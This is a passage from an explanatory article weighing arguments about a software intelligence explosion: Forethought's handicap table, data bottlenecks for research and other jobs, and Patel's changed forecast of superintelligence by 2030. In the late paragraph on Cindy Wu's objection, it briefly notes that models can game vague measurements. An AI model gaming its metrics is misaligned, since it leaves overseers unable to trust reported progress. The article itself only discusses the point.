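The argument concerns a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then speed up the research, on roughly the same computing hardware. Forethought claims that passing the ceiling makes every later step harder by about the same proportion, so if each step would otherwise have been faster than the one before, it still will be. In the invented example below, each step originally takes half as long as the last.

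| Step | No handicap | Each step takes 50% longer | The handicap doubles at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| Total | 21 months | 31.5 months | 54 months |

The middle column is Forethought's case, which assumes a constant handicap. The last column shows that progress stops accelerating if the handicap instead grows as fast as the steps would have shrunk. A constant handicap is believable in mathematics, where a proof checker works as well on a hard proof as on an easy one. It is less believable where the model has to judge its own work, as in R-Zero.

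Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. Developers have been approaching the ceiling in many subjects for a while, and Forethought observes that if progress in those subjects hasn't slowed, passing the ceiling may not matter much either.

A second handicap would come from new research methods. Models understand the Transformer well partly because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs about it. If AI systems invent a replacement, no comparable material will exist, and they will have to write it themselves. Forethought would be surprised if these handicaps together made the intelligence explosion take more than twice as long.

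In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought is less confident about the years before such an explosion. It thinks data could significantly delay when AI matches human AI researchers, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little record of good research judgement. If skills transfer poorly, developers may have to build data for most parts of a researcher's job. Patel made a similar argument in June.

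### Jobs that leave no record

If AI research becomes automated, the resulting systems would still have to learn thousands of other jobs. Forethought argues that they will need no more examples than people do, because a good learning method works in many subjects even when a model trained in one of them doesn't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, for example, although a network trained on chess is useless at Go. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

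Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks this underestimates the problem. He told Transformer that much of the necessary data doesn't exist, because people hold the knowledge in their heads or nobody has yet done the relevant studies. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, he would expect the first round of recordings to fail and later rounds to take months. He thinks such delays could add several years.

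Reed's objection is serious for jobs where results take years to appear, because a better learning method can help when data is scarce but not when it doesn't exist. For ordinary office work, the two sides are closer than they seem. Both expect recordings or direct experience to be necessary, and they disagree about how many rounds it will take. Companies may also refuse to share the practices that give them an advantage, though Forethought expects many to accept deals in which only they can use the trained model.

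Researchers at AI companies are also unsure how well skills learned in simulations carry over to real work. Patel (2026) asked three of them in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* what could still prevent superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, said models might excel at anything people turn into a training environment and still fall short elsewhere. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some general improvement.

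### Patel's change of forecast

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's results in mathematics were a major reason for the change. He also cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier and attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI.

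Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, keeps much of his June argument. He still calls data a big part of AI progress and says that models' weak learning makes them less productive at work. But he changed his mind about who has to improve the data. He now thinks that machine-learning researchers can do it without being experts in anything else, which is close to Greenblatt's position in August. If so, AI that can do machine-learning research can improve the data too.

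The September experiment that Patel cites supports only part of this claim. It shows that researchers improved pretraining text by filtering it. Patel also credits better synthetic data, which the published experiment didn't examine. The experiment also provides no evidence on whether researchers could replace the lawyers and doctors who write rubrics.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that somebody has to turn vague goals into measurements that a model can't game, and that this work also requires data and environments. Patel answered that AI research already has good measurements, such as a model's loss on unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. But loss is a poor guide to choosing data. Patel and Han couldn't use it to compare their models because they had trained them on different datasets, so they had to rely on noisier benchmark scores.

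The new forecast therefore assumes a different solution to the shortage of expert examples. In June, Patel expected developers to need experts for each skill, but in November he expected AI to first get good at AI research, where many results are easy to check, and then find ways to learn from fewer examples. He notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job.
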